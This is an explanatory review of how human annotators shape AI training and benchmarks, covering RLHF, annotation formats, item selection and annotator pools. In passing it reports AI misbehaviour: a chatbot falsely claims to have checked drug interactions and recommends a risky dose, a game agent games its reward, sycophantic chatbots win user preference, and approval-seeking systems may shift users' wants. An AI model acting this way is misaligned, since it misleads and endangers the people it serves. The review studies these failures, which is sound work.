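# Human judgement in AI data annotation and benchmark design

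## What human-in-the-loop annotation is and how it is meant to align AI

Human-in-the-loop annotation is the practice of having people judge the material that developers use to train and test AI systems. These people are called annotators (also raters or labellers), and each thing they judge is called an item, such as a photograph, a forum comment, a chatbot's reply, or a pair of replies side by side. Developers train models to reproduce or satisfy these judgements, and score finished models against them. Alignment here means getting a system to do what people want or need from it, and annotation is one of the main ways developers try to achieve this.

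*Who judges the judges?* (2026), a paper on monitoring chatbots for compliance with rules, includes an exchange about drug interactions. A user says their doctor has prescribed ibuprofen for back pain and asks whether they can take it with their anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. The chatbot says yes, claims to have checked the interactions and recommends 400 mg three times a day, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The reply fails every point of a four-point transparency checklist and scores zero. That score is a gold label, the answer that developers treat as correct for the item.

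Suppose the chatbot also produces a second reply, which explains the bleeding risk and tells the person to call the doctor or a pharmacist before taking anything. An annotator who reads both replies and picks the better one makes a preference comparison. Developers can use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies no person has read and gives high scores to the kind that annotators picked. Annotators can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a reply. For a question about high blood pressure, one criterion in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is met only if the reply names a standard second-line class of drug and a correct starting dose. A few hundred medicine questions, with gold labels or rubrics and a rule for adding up the marks, make a benchmark, which is a fixed test that developers can use to compare systems.

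### Where human judgement enters

Such a chatbot depends on human judgement at three points. Early on, annotators label data that the model learns from directly. They might tag forum posts about medicines as sound or dangerous, or write good replies for the chatbot to imitate.

Once the chatbot can write fluently, developers use annotators' judgements to steer it, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the usual procedure into four steps: annotators rank replies, developers merge the rankings where several annotators judged the same reply, a reward model learns from the rankings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

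Testing comes next, and somebody has to choose the questions, decide what a correct answer contains and mark the replies. For *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (2026), Sametinger, Maas and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini in June 2024 about precautions, storage, side effects and interactions for 20 cancer drugs. They split the replies into statements and marked each one true, partly true or false against fact sheets from a specialist centre. A medical student marked first, then a clinical pharmacist and a physician reviewed the marks. Mean accuracy was 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini, but the replies covered only about 60% and 69% of the relevant points in the fact sheets, and Copilot's required a college reading level. Both chatbots are long out of date, but the point about grading still holds, since a test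 of accuracy alone would have passed replies that left out roughly a third of the relevant points.

Developers use the results to guide the next round of annotation. If the chatbot keeps failing on drug interactions, they collect more comparisons on that topic, retrain it, and have annotators judge the new replies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran this cycle continuously in their experiments for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and the fresh comparisons stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

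### From expert corpora to expert rubrics

Annotation is much older than chatbots, and for most of its history researchers assumed that each item had one right answer. Linguistic corpora such as the Penn Treebank are the classic case. The Treebank holds over 4.5 million words of American English (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993, *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*). Between 1989 and 1992, the project marked these words for part of speech and more than half of them for sentence structure. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), early language researchers took their labels from domain experts and treated any disagreement as error.

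Expert annotation is slow and expensive. In 2005 Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay people to do small tasks. In 2008 *Cheap and Fast* compared labels from its workers with existing expert labels on five language tasks, including recognising emotion in text and putting events in order. Agreement was high on all five, which was very good news for a field short of labelled data.

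ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li began in 2006, used the method on a much larger scale. Undergraduates did the first labelling; from 2007 Li used Mechanical Turk, where more than 49,000 workers labelled 3.2 million images. Each worker saw a definition of an object and a set of candidate pictures, and confirmed which pictures contained it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports a quality check that found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. This is impressive, though the question was easy because workers could see the answer in the picture. An annual competition used images from the collection from 2010 to 2017, and a deep neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). By then, crowd labels were used both to train models and to test them.

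Preference comparisons changed the annotator's task to choosing the better of two outputs. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. With about an hour of human time and no hand-written scoring formula, the system learned to make a simulated robot do a backflip. By 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic were training language models on comparisons between written replies. These comparisons often have no single right answer, but Xu and colleagues point out that the major public preference datasets still either had one annotator per item or merged several opinions into one label.

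Experts have since returned in a different role. Language models now do much of the simple labelling that crowds used to do, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues for reserving scarce expert time for the difficult cases. Firms such as Mercor recruit physicians, lawyers and engineers to write and grade tasks for AI companies. Rubrics are a large part of this work. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists in travel planning and academic research wrote criteria for training AI agents. Each criterion had to contain one checkable assertion with an explicit condition for passing.

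### Why annotation might align a system

The case for using annotation to align AI starts with how poorly formulas capture what people want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes an agent that developers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Everyday tasks are harder still because they have no built-in score. A formula that scored replies about ibuprofen by counting warnings would give full marks to a chatbot that warned about everything, and one that rewarded any mention of a doctor would have much the same problem. People can often tell a good reply from a bad one even when they cannot state the rule, so developers collect those judgements and train a model on them.

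In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base this approach on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and the second is that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption seems safe for a backflip, which almost anyone can recognise but few could program. It seems much less safe for the ibuprofen question, because a reader without medical training can see that a reply is clear and polite and have no idea that it is dangerous. Leike and colleagues foresaw tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, and proposed using already-trained models to help with the judging. An older solution is to hire experts, in this case pharmacists.

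For the argument to reach the people who use the finished chatbot, four things have to hold:

1. Annotators' judgements reflect what people need.
2. Aggregation, the merging of several annotators' answers into one, preserves those judgements.
3. Training gets the model to learn them, and not some feature that happens to accompany them.
4. Tests detect the failures that remain.

Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another, and there is evidence of problems with each.

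Leike and colleagues leave aside whose preferences should count, and developers have answered that question differently. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF: "we are aligning to our preferences". Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' own views to new cases, give independent evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. A pharmacist's word should outweigh a crowd's on whether ibuprofen is safe with an anticoagulant, because that is a matter for evidence, but whether a chatbot should recommend doses at all is closer to a public decision. Annotators who are told to check that replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" have to guess which role they have.

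Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements, and merging the annotations into a single label hides the others.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. The ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusal language as with text measures of qualities, such as factuality, that people had earlier scored for importance. This does not show that length itself raised the ratings, since a longer reply may well contain more information. Still, a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour length as readily as accuracy.

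Tests can also miss failures. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had three doctors write ten medical scenarios and four others list the conditions that could explain them. Three models, given the scenarios directly, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who worked through the same scenarios with the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and a control group who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge did better. People left out symptoms or did not take up correct suggestions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may draw more information out of patients, but the exam scores did not reveal the problem. The exam had weak construct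 validity for this purpose because it measured medical knowledge rather than whether patients got help they could use.

### What people choose, endorse and benefit from

A preference comparison records which reply a person chose. That choice can differ from what they would endorse if they knew the facts and had time to think, and both can differ from what benefits them. For example, someone in pain may choose a reply that says yes to ibuprofen, but if they were told about the bleeding risk, they would probably endorse one that sent them to a pharmacist. They would benefit from pain relief without a bleed, and whether they get it depends on their body and what they do next, regardless of which reply they preferred.

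Gabriel considers revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests as goals for AI, and finds a problem with each. Revealed preferences are easy to observe in people's choices, but people choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and come to want less when they have had little. Informed preferences remove mistakes of fact, but a fully informed person can still want to hurt someone. People widely agree that interests such as health and security matter, but nobody can observe a person's well-being directly, and serving one person's interests can wrong another. He favours principles that combine these elements and that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

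Some evidence suggests that the gap between what people choose and what benefits them matters for chatbots in particular. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with three AI systems, one sycophantic (inclined to agree and flatter), one neutral and one challenging, and chose which to go on talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Wanting to feel understood is a good reason to choose someone to talk to, but it becomes a problem when developers treat the choice as a judgement of the advice.

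Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same gap in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, with severe distortion of beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later expressed regret, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Users who leave feedback may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a machine.

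*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as informative about people's values, and so as useful proxies, but denies that they are the target of alignment. The results of Chen and colleagues fit that view fairly well. People who said they cared about a quality favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, though their stated priorities did not predict higher ratings for replies that scored well on text measures of it. Asking people what they would endorse has limits too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction with the system, so a chatbot could earn approval by changing what its users want.

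How far an annotator can stand in for the user depends on the question. A pharmacist can write the gold label, or reference answer, for a question about avoiding a bleed, because nobody disputes that the patient needs to avoid one. But if people must discover their values for themselves, as Sharma and colleagues hold, no expert can supply the right answer for someone writing to an estranged partner. The nearest thing to a gold label is then the sender's own judgement some weeks later, which annotators cannot capture by comparing responses for a few seconds.

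## Choosing the questions, the answer format and the responses shown

Annotators can only answer the questions they are given, about the items they are shown, in a format the interface accepts. Developers usually select the items first, then write guidelines, choose an answer format, and test the task on a few people before paying for the full run. For a preference comparison, they also decide which responses to show. All of these decisions affect the labels, and some prevent annotators from giving answers they would have liked to give.

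### Selecting the items

The simplest method is to draw items at random from the material the system will handle. A random sample roughly preserves the true proportions, so if 3% of the sampled messages about medicines are dangerous, about 3% of all such messages probably are. But when the thing of interest is rare, a random sample contains few examples of it. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, wanted news-site comments that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Few comments do, so the team first scored comments with a model and sent annotators mostly those likely to qualify. This produced plenty of examples, but their share of the annotated comments doesn't indicate how common they are on news sites.

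Active learning uses the model being trained to choose which items people label. Annotators label a small starting set, developers train a model on it, and the model estimates an answer for every unlabelled item. Annotators then label the items with the least certain estimates, developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. For a filter that detects dangerous messages, annotators would label a message with an estimated 50% chance of being dangerous long before one with a 1% chance. The same method works for preference comparisons. The usual reward model scores each response and uses the gap between two scores to estimate the chance that people will prefer one response to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, so *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats pairs with nearly equal scores as the most informative.

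The price is a biased sample. Even if the starting set is representative, borderline items come to dominate it, as *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) points out, and average error on the labelled items no longer estimates average error in the population. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct for this by weighting each item according to how likely the selection rule was to pick it. For the m-th of M items labelled from a pool of N, picked with probability q, the weight is

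1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

Under random choice, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If annotators label only a small part of the pool, an item that was twice as likely to be picked as under random choice gets a weight of about one half. The correction works fully only if every unlabelled item has some chance of selection, which developers can ensure by picking at random some of the time. Applying the correction during training improved simple models such as linear regression, but it sometimes failed to help neural networks or made them worse, because the bias can help them generalise. A team might therefore leave the bias uncorrected in training, but should account for it when estimating how often a system fails.

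Items that the model gets wrong with high confidence are a more worrying problem. If the filter has learned to treat polite messages as safe, it will confidently label a polite question about mixing ibuprofen with an anticoagulant as safe, and annotators may never see it. *D-CALM* (2023) describes how such errors build up, and proposes grouping similar items into clusters and sampling from every cluster.

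It is unclear whether active learning is worth using for modern language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared it with random selection while training models of up to 7 billion parameters, with AI systems as annotators. Active learning did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did, however, protect one fragile model from collapses in general ability. The study tested only one method, which picked the prompts the model was least sure how to answer and then the response pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. This is nearly the opposite of choosing near-ties, so the result does not show whether choosing near-ties helps.

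### Writing the guidelines

The guidelines that explain a question to annotators can be prescriptive or descriptive. Annotators following prescriptive guidelines all apply one rule, whatever they think of it, while those following descriptive guidelines give their own views. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues proposed this distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) and think neither kind is better in general. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive guidelines, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

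The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines changes what disagreement between annotators means. Under prescriptive guidelines, two different answers show that someone misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear, and either problem needs fixing. Under descriptive guidelines, the difference may be what the researchers wanted to record or it may be a mistake, and they cannot tell which from the labels alone.

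Röttger and colleagues had 60 people, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group got the second question with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.20 for the personal-opinion group, 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the control group. The control group had a definition and still agreed no better than people giving personal opinions, so a sentence defining "harmful" at the top of the screen may do very little. High agreement shows only that annotators applied the same rule, which may still be a bad one.

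Prescriptive and descriptive datasets both take a lot of work to do well. Prescriptive guidelines can be long (those for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages), but they can't cover every case, and somebody has to decide whose beliefs they follow. Outsiders can, however, read written rules and object to them. A descriptive dataset needs many annotators for each item to give a good picture of a population's views. Sap and colleagues, whom Röttger and colleagues cite, collected views on toxicity from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

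The worst option is to leave annotators unsure whether to apply a rule or give their own view, because their labels will then mix the two and be hard to use as either. Where there is a rule, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each item. If two annotators disagree, the developer can then see whether they read one guideline differently or relied on different ones.

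### Choosing the answer format

| Format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Category, such as "safe" or "dangerous" | Which side of a line an item falls on | How close to the line it is, and anything the categories do not name |
| Rating scale, such as 1 to 7 | How good a response seems on its own | Differences between responses with the same score; one person's 5 may be another's 6 |
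| Pairwise choice | Which of two responses is better | How much better, why, and whether either is acceptable |
| Free-text explanation | The annotator's reasons, including ones the designers never thought of | A value that developers can count without interpreting the text first |
| Demonstration, a response the annotator writes | A complete example of what to do | How other responses compare, and anything the annotator could not have written |

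If both replies about ibuprofen recommend a dangerous dose, a pairwise choice still marks one as better. Ratings could show that both are bad, but many annotators find it hard to score a poem or a long piece of advice on its own. Developers can combine formats, such as by asking for a choice and then a sentence of explanation, though this takes more time per item.

Ratings and choices can disagree about which response is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same responses or call them equal. The order implied by the ratings matched the choices in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. Most of the mismatches were partial. In 45% of the comparisons one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two gave opposite winners in just 14.2%. People also disagree when they use the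 same format. When a tie against a winner counts as half an agreement, a fourth annotator's choices matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. By the same scoring, the two formats agree about 63% of the time, so much of the mismatch between them may be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

A second experiment gives better evidence that format matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, both supplied by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. When people judged the results by pairwise choice, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were nearly equal, at about 4 points for the model trained on choices and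 5 for the one trained on ratings.

The mismatches between formats were most common for responses of similar quality, where annotators also disagreed more with one another. Active learning that selects near-ties may therefore spend the annotation budget on the comparisons whose answers vary most with the format and the annotator.

The layout of the questions also affects the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All versions used the same tweets and definitions. Annotators reported hate speech 26.8% of the time when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% of the time when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. Models trained on the single-screen labels also predicted offensive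 language differently from models trained on the other four sets. Nobody can say which layout is correct because there is no independent right answer, but Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. AI annotators are also sensitive to task design. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports that a change of design can move different models' labels in opposite directions, and concludes that researchers should compare several designs before trusting an estimate.

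### Choosing the responses to compare

In a preference comparison, a language model usually writes several responses to the same prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious annotator picks the best of them, and the dataset records a preference for that reply.

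A survey of 15,000 people, conducted through the polling firm YouGov, measured how far models' answers fall short of the range people want. It included 3,000 people each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses to each. One response was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The other three came from the same model: two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, and one struck a balance.

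The analysis used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual autonomy). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, environmental protection, a say in decisions). A traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced choice 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression choice 1. A person's position was the average of their scores. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o as a judge to compare each answer with the balanced response.

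People varied widely within every country. In English, nearly all the models' scores were both secular-rational and self-expressive. When Zhang and colleagues say the models matched 41% of human preferences, they are counting the people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, but in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

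The 41% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the main analysis drops every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer. Participants chose it often, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. The analysis drops these cases because that answer usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave one end of the scale two of the four options. But this also removes many cases in which people were happy with what a model writes by default, and it leaves few choices per person. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a typical American's position on both dimensions together rests on five or six choices, and some of the spread between people is probably chance. When the default answers are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, although a sizeable group in each country still leans towards survival values.

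The evidence about which responses annotators are shown is stronger. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers independently from a model, as is usual, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help. GPT-4o began all four of its answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" with "Of course!" and asked each time what was on the user's mind.

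Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response in the set makes similar responses less likely. They asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, though the instruction named neither. GPT-4o's answers to the procrastinator then included an offer to talk through the task, a suggestion to try it for five minutes, and a defence of slowing down.

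The training experiment used prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset. GPT-4o acted as the annotator and always chose the response closest to one value. The researchers trained Llama models on those choices, then used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained model expressed the value better than the original did. The table gives these win rates for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model after training on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. A score of 50% means no change.

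| Value to be learned | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, diverse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

A single model asked to vary its responses did better than 21 models sampled in the ordinary way. Other training methods gave less consistent results. Some runs reached only 55% for secular-rational values. When the researchers put ten examples in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it, the diverse responses reached 43% on survival values, compared with 49% for responses from the 21 models.

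The judge matched hand labels 80% to 91% of the time on the survey responses, and 86% and 78% of the time on the two dimensions in the training data. The same judge chose the responses and marked the results, so the experiment can show which dataset best teaches the judge's preferences, even where the judge misreads a value. But no human annotators took part in this experiment, so it is unknown whether real users would prefer the retrained models. Zhang and colleagues consider their negative result the stronger one, because if ordinary sampling misses two dimensions this broad, it probably misses subtler ones too. They measured the benefit of diverse sampling only on these two dimensions. The evidence is also limited to sixty prompts, none of which came from the participants.

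They then used the method for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Its guidelines are descriptive and tell annotators to rely only on their own opinion. Annotators also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons, and one praised a response for "its measured advice". Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but the instructions and explanations were in English, which excluded people who do not speak English.

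### Piloting and revising the task

Problems with a task often show up only when people try it, and annotators are well placed to explain them. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, for example, built a benchmark of 11,973 comments labelled for prosocial qualities, which help people talk across divisions, and for some qualities that do the opposite. The team began with more than 20 candidate qualities. In a first pilot, 40 crowdworkers labelled about 200 posts, and agreement was poor, between 0.09 and 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. After the team refined the definitions, agreement in a second pilot was between 0.12 and 0.43. Based on these results, the team chose reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, alienation and moral outrage.

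The team then hired two groups of four annotators for 17 hours a week over ten weeks. In three training sessions, the members of each group labelled examples separately and then discussed their differences. Some annotators found "compassion" ambiguous because it could mean seeing another person's point of view or sharing their feelings, so the team revised the definitions. It did not change them after training ended, but a researcher continued to meet each group weekly to discuss hard cases.

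Annotators were still finding new difficulties weeks later. One said they had to devise more specific definitions as the project went on, so the task may have kept changing after the written definitions stopped changing. Some annotators also did not know enough about Canadian politics to follow the comments, and in later batches the team dropped comments that mentioned Trudeau or Canada. When a batch was mostly hostile, agreement on compassion and reasoning fell because annotators were straining to find examples of either.

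Agreement was much higher than in an earlier project whose crowdworkers had no way to give feedback. Alpha rose by an average of 0.25 across the five qualities with comparable data, and from 0.19 to 0.63 for curiosity. This was not a controlled experiment, and the new annotators had also been interviewed and trained, so it is hard to tell how much the weekly discussions added. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also slow and costly.

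People who meet every week may also come to agree because they have learned how the others read comments, and a stranger might read them differently. All the annotators lived in the United States, and none of those who answered a survey placed themselves at the political centre or right of it. A conservative reader might well count different comments as "moral outrage".

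## Who the annotators are and how the choice changes the labels

Developers draw annotators from five main pools: crowdworkers, contracted staff, credentialled professionals, the system's own users, and people sampled to match a population. The pools overlap because a firm can hire a pharmacist as a contractor and a crowdwork site can supply a matched sample. The choice of pool affects cost, speed and, for many items, which answer becomes the gold label.

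| Pool | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Many simple judgements, or a wide spread of opinions, at low cost | Little specialist knowledge, and some people rush |
| Contracted staff | Applying long guidelines consistently for months | They may come to judge as the company does and less as a user would |
| Credentialled professionals | Questions where a layperson would miss a mistake | High cost, and expertise in one field may not carry over to another |
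| Users | Real questions from people who know what they wanted | Developers can't choose who responds, and users may not notice errors |
| Representative samples | Estimating what a population thinks | They match the population on only a few characteristics |

### Recruiting and checking each pool

Crowdworkers sign up on sites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific and choose from the tasks open to them. Researchers often include attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right, and look for suspicious patterns afterwards. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, then discarded the work of 19 of them. The warning signs included giving every conversation the same label and often taking less than half the median time of 120 seconds. These signs are reasonable, but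 a person who sincerely found every conversation safe would also look suspicious.

Contracted staff get detailed guidelines, and other contractors check their work. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several responses, watching for flattery and for language that makes ChatGPT sound human. Using real prompts is a big advantage over using ones that annotators invent. But the contractor has to guess what the user wanted, and the process has no step for asking the user. The reviews also let strangers read private conversations. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal details but acknowledges that some get through.

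Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit credentialled professionals. Scale started with basic text and image labelling and gradually added contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees, according to Fortune (2025). Mercor's recruits have described an interview with an AI system followed by a background check. Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a doctorate, according to a Slashdot summary of WIRED's reporting. A degree is better evidence that someone knows a subject than that they can mark other people's answers consistently.

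Users are the cheapest annotators, since a chatbot needs only a thumbs-up button to collect their ratings. They know what they were trying to do, but the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that users can be pleased with a bad answer.

Researchers build a representative sample by setting quotas so that it matches census figures for characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. Such a sample is better suited to public decisions than to medical questions, which most people in it couldn't answer.

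### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

Researchers can see how much the choice of annotators matters by giving the same items to two groups of annotators. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyses MultiPref, an existing dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, which left no majority label among them. Jha's main analysis therefore covers only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these. In most of those cases, one pair called a tie and the other picked a winner, but on 9.2% of the items the pairs picked opposite winners.

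Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because items on which people agree are probably easier. That is plausible, but across all 10,461 items the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling splits. The 2.5% comes from counting every split as a tie, which leaves few items on which the two pools can name opposite winners.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from expertise. Each item had only two experts, so they can't be compared with a second pair, and two pairs from the same pool might also reach opposite verdicts fairly often. A second dataset, MT-Bench, gives some reason to suspect this. Its authors and a group of recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items, although neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers. The data also can't show who is right when experts and crowdworkers disagree.

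The six models ranked in the same order on both datasets, whichever pool supplied the labels. A ranking averages over thousands of items, so reversals in one model's favour can cancel reversals against it. A reward model, however, learns from each comparison, so Jha suspects that the choice of pool matters more when training one, but did not test this.

Jha then estimated whether a longer ranking would also stay the same if the annotator pool changed. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the lower-ranked one gains on the other by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, roughly 1.9 × √2.

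The six models' win rates span about 20 points. Six models spread evenly over that range would be 4.0 points apart, and if the shifts follow a normal distribution, each neighbouring pair has about a 6% chance of swapping. There are five such pairs, so the chance that at least one swaps is about

1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27.

Ten models over the same range would be only 2.2 points apart. Each pair's chance of swapping rises to about 20%, and there are now nine pairs:

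1 − 0.80⁹ ≈ 0.87.

Jha's own figures, which involve less rounding, are 0.28 and 0.86. For twenty models the estimate is 0.9997.

A ranking of dozens of closely matched models is clearly more fragile than a ranking of six, but the exact numbers are less trustworthy. When Jha repeatedly resampled the items and recomputed both rankings, the two differed 28% of the time. Jha treats this as confirmation because it matches the estimate for six evenly spaced models. But the real models were not evenly spaced. Two of them were only 0.8 points apart, and the same method gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. With all the actual gaps, it gives about a 60% chance that the ranking changes, so it may overstate how easily models swap. Jha acknowledges that the estimate assumes the shifts are independent and roughly normal, with only six models to check this against.

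Aroyo and colleagues found a larger and more one-sided gap. Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The majority rule may explain part of the gap, since a conversation that 45% of people find unsafe still counts as safe. The experts also write Google's guidelines for annotators, so they know the policy far better than outsiders do. Their labels are better for judging whether a response breaks the policy, but the crowd's are better evidence of what ordinary people find unsafe.

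### Differences by background

A crowd's answers can also depend on who is in it. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of annotators in 12 groups, defined by three age bands and four ethnic categories. Every annotator judged every conversation, so differences between groups could not come from seeing different material.

Ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another. Latino annotators agreed most on one measure and white annotators on two others. After screening, each ethnic group had 13 to 25 people, so a few individuals could change the result. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some characteristics matter more than others for judgements of safety, and that sincere differences are hard to separate from mistakes. They also cite earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, in which African American and LGBTQ annotators gave significantly different toxicity ratings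 from people in neither group.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) drew its participants from far more of the world. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, at £9 an hour, to talk with 21 language models and rate their responses. They matched 300 participants in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States to simplified census data, and recruited the rest through 33 separate country studies. Participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

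The ranking of models depended on where the participants were from. Relative to the overall ranking, Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

Participants also chose their own topics, so people in different regions often rated answers to different questions. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. Kirk and colleagues still found disagreement when they looked at people who had asked nearly the same thing. One such group, who had all asked whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

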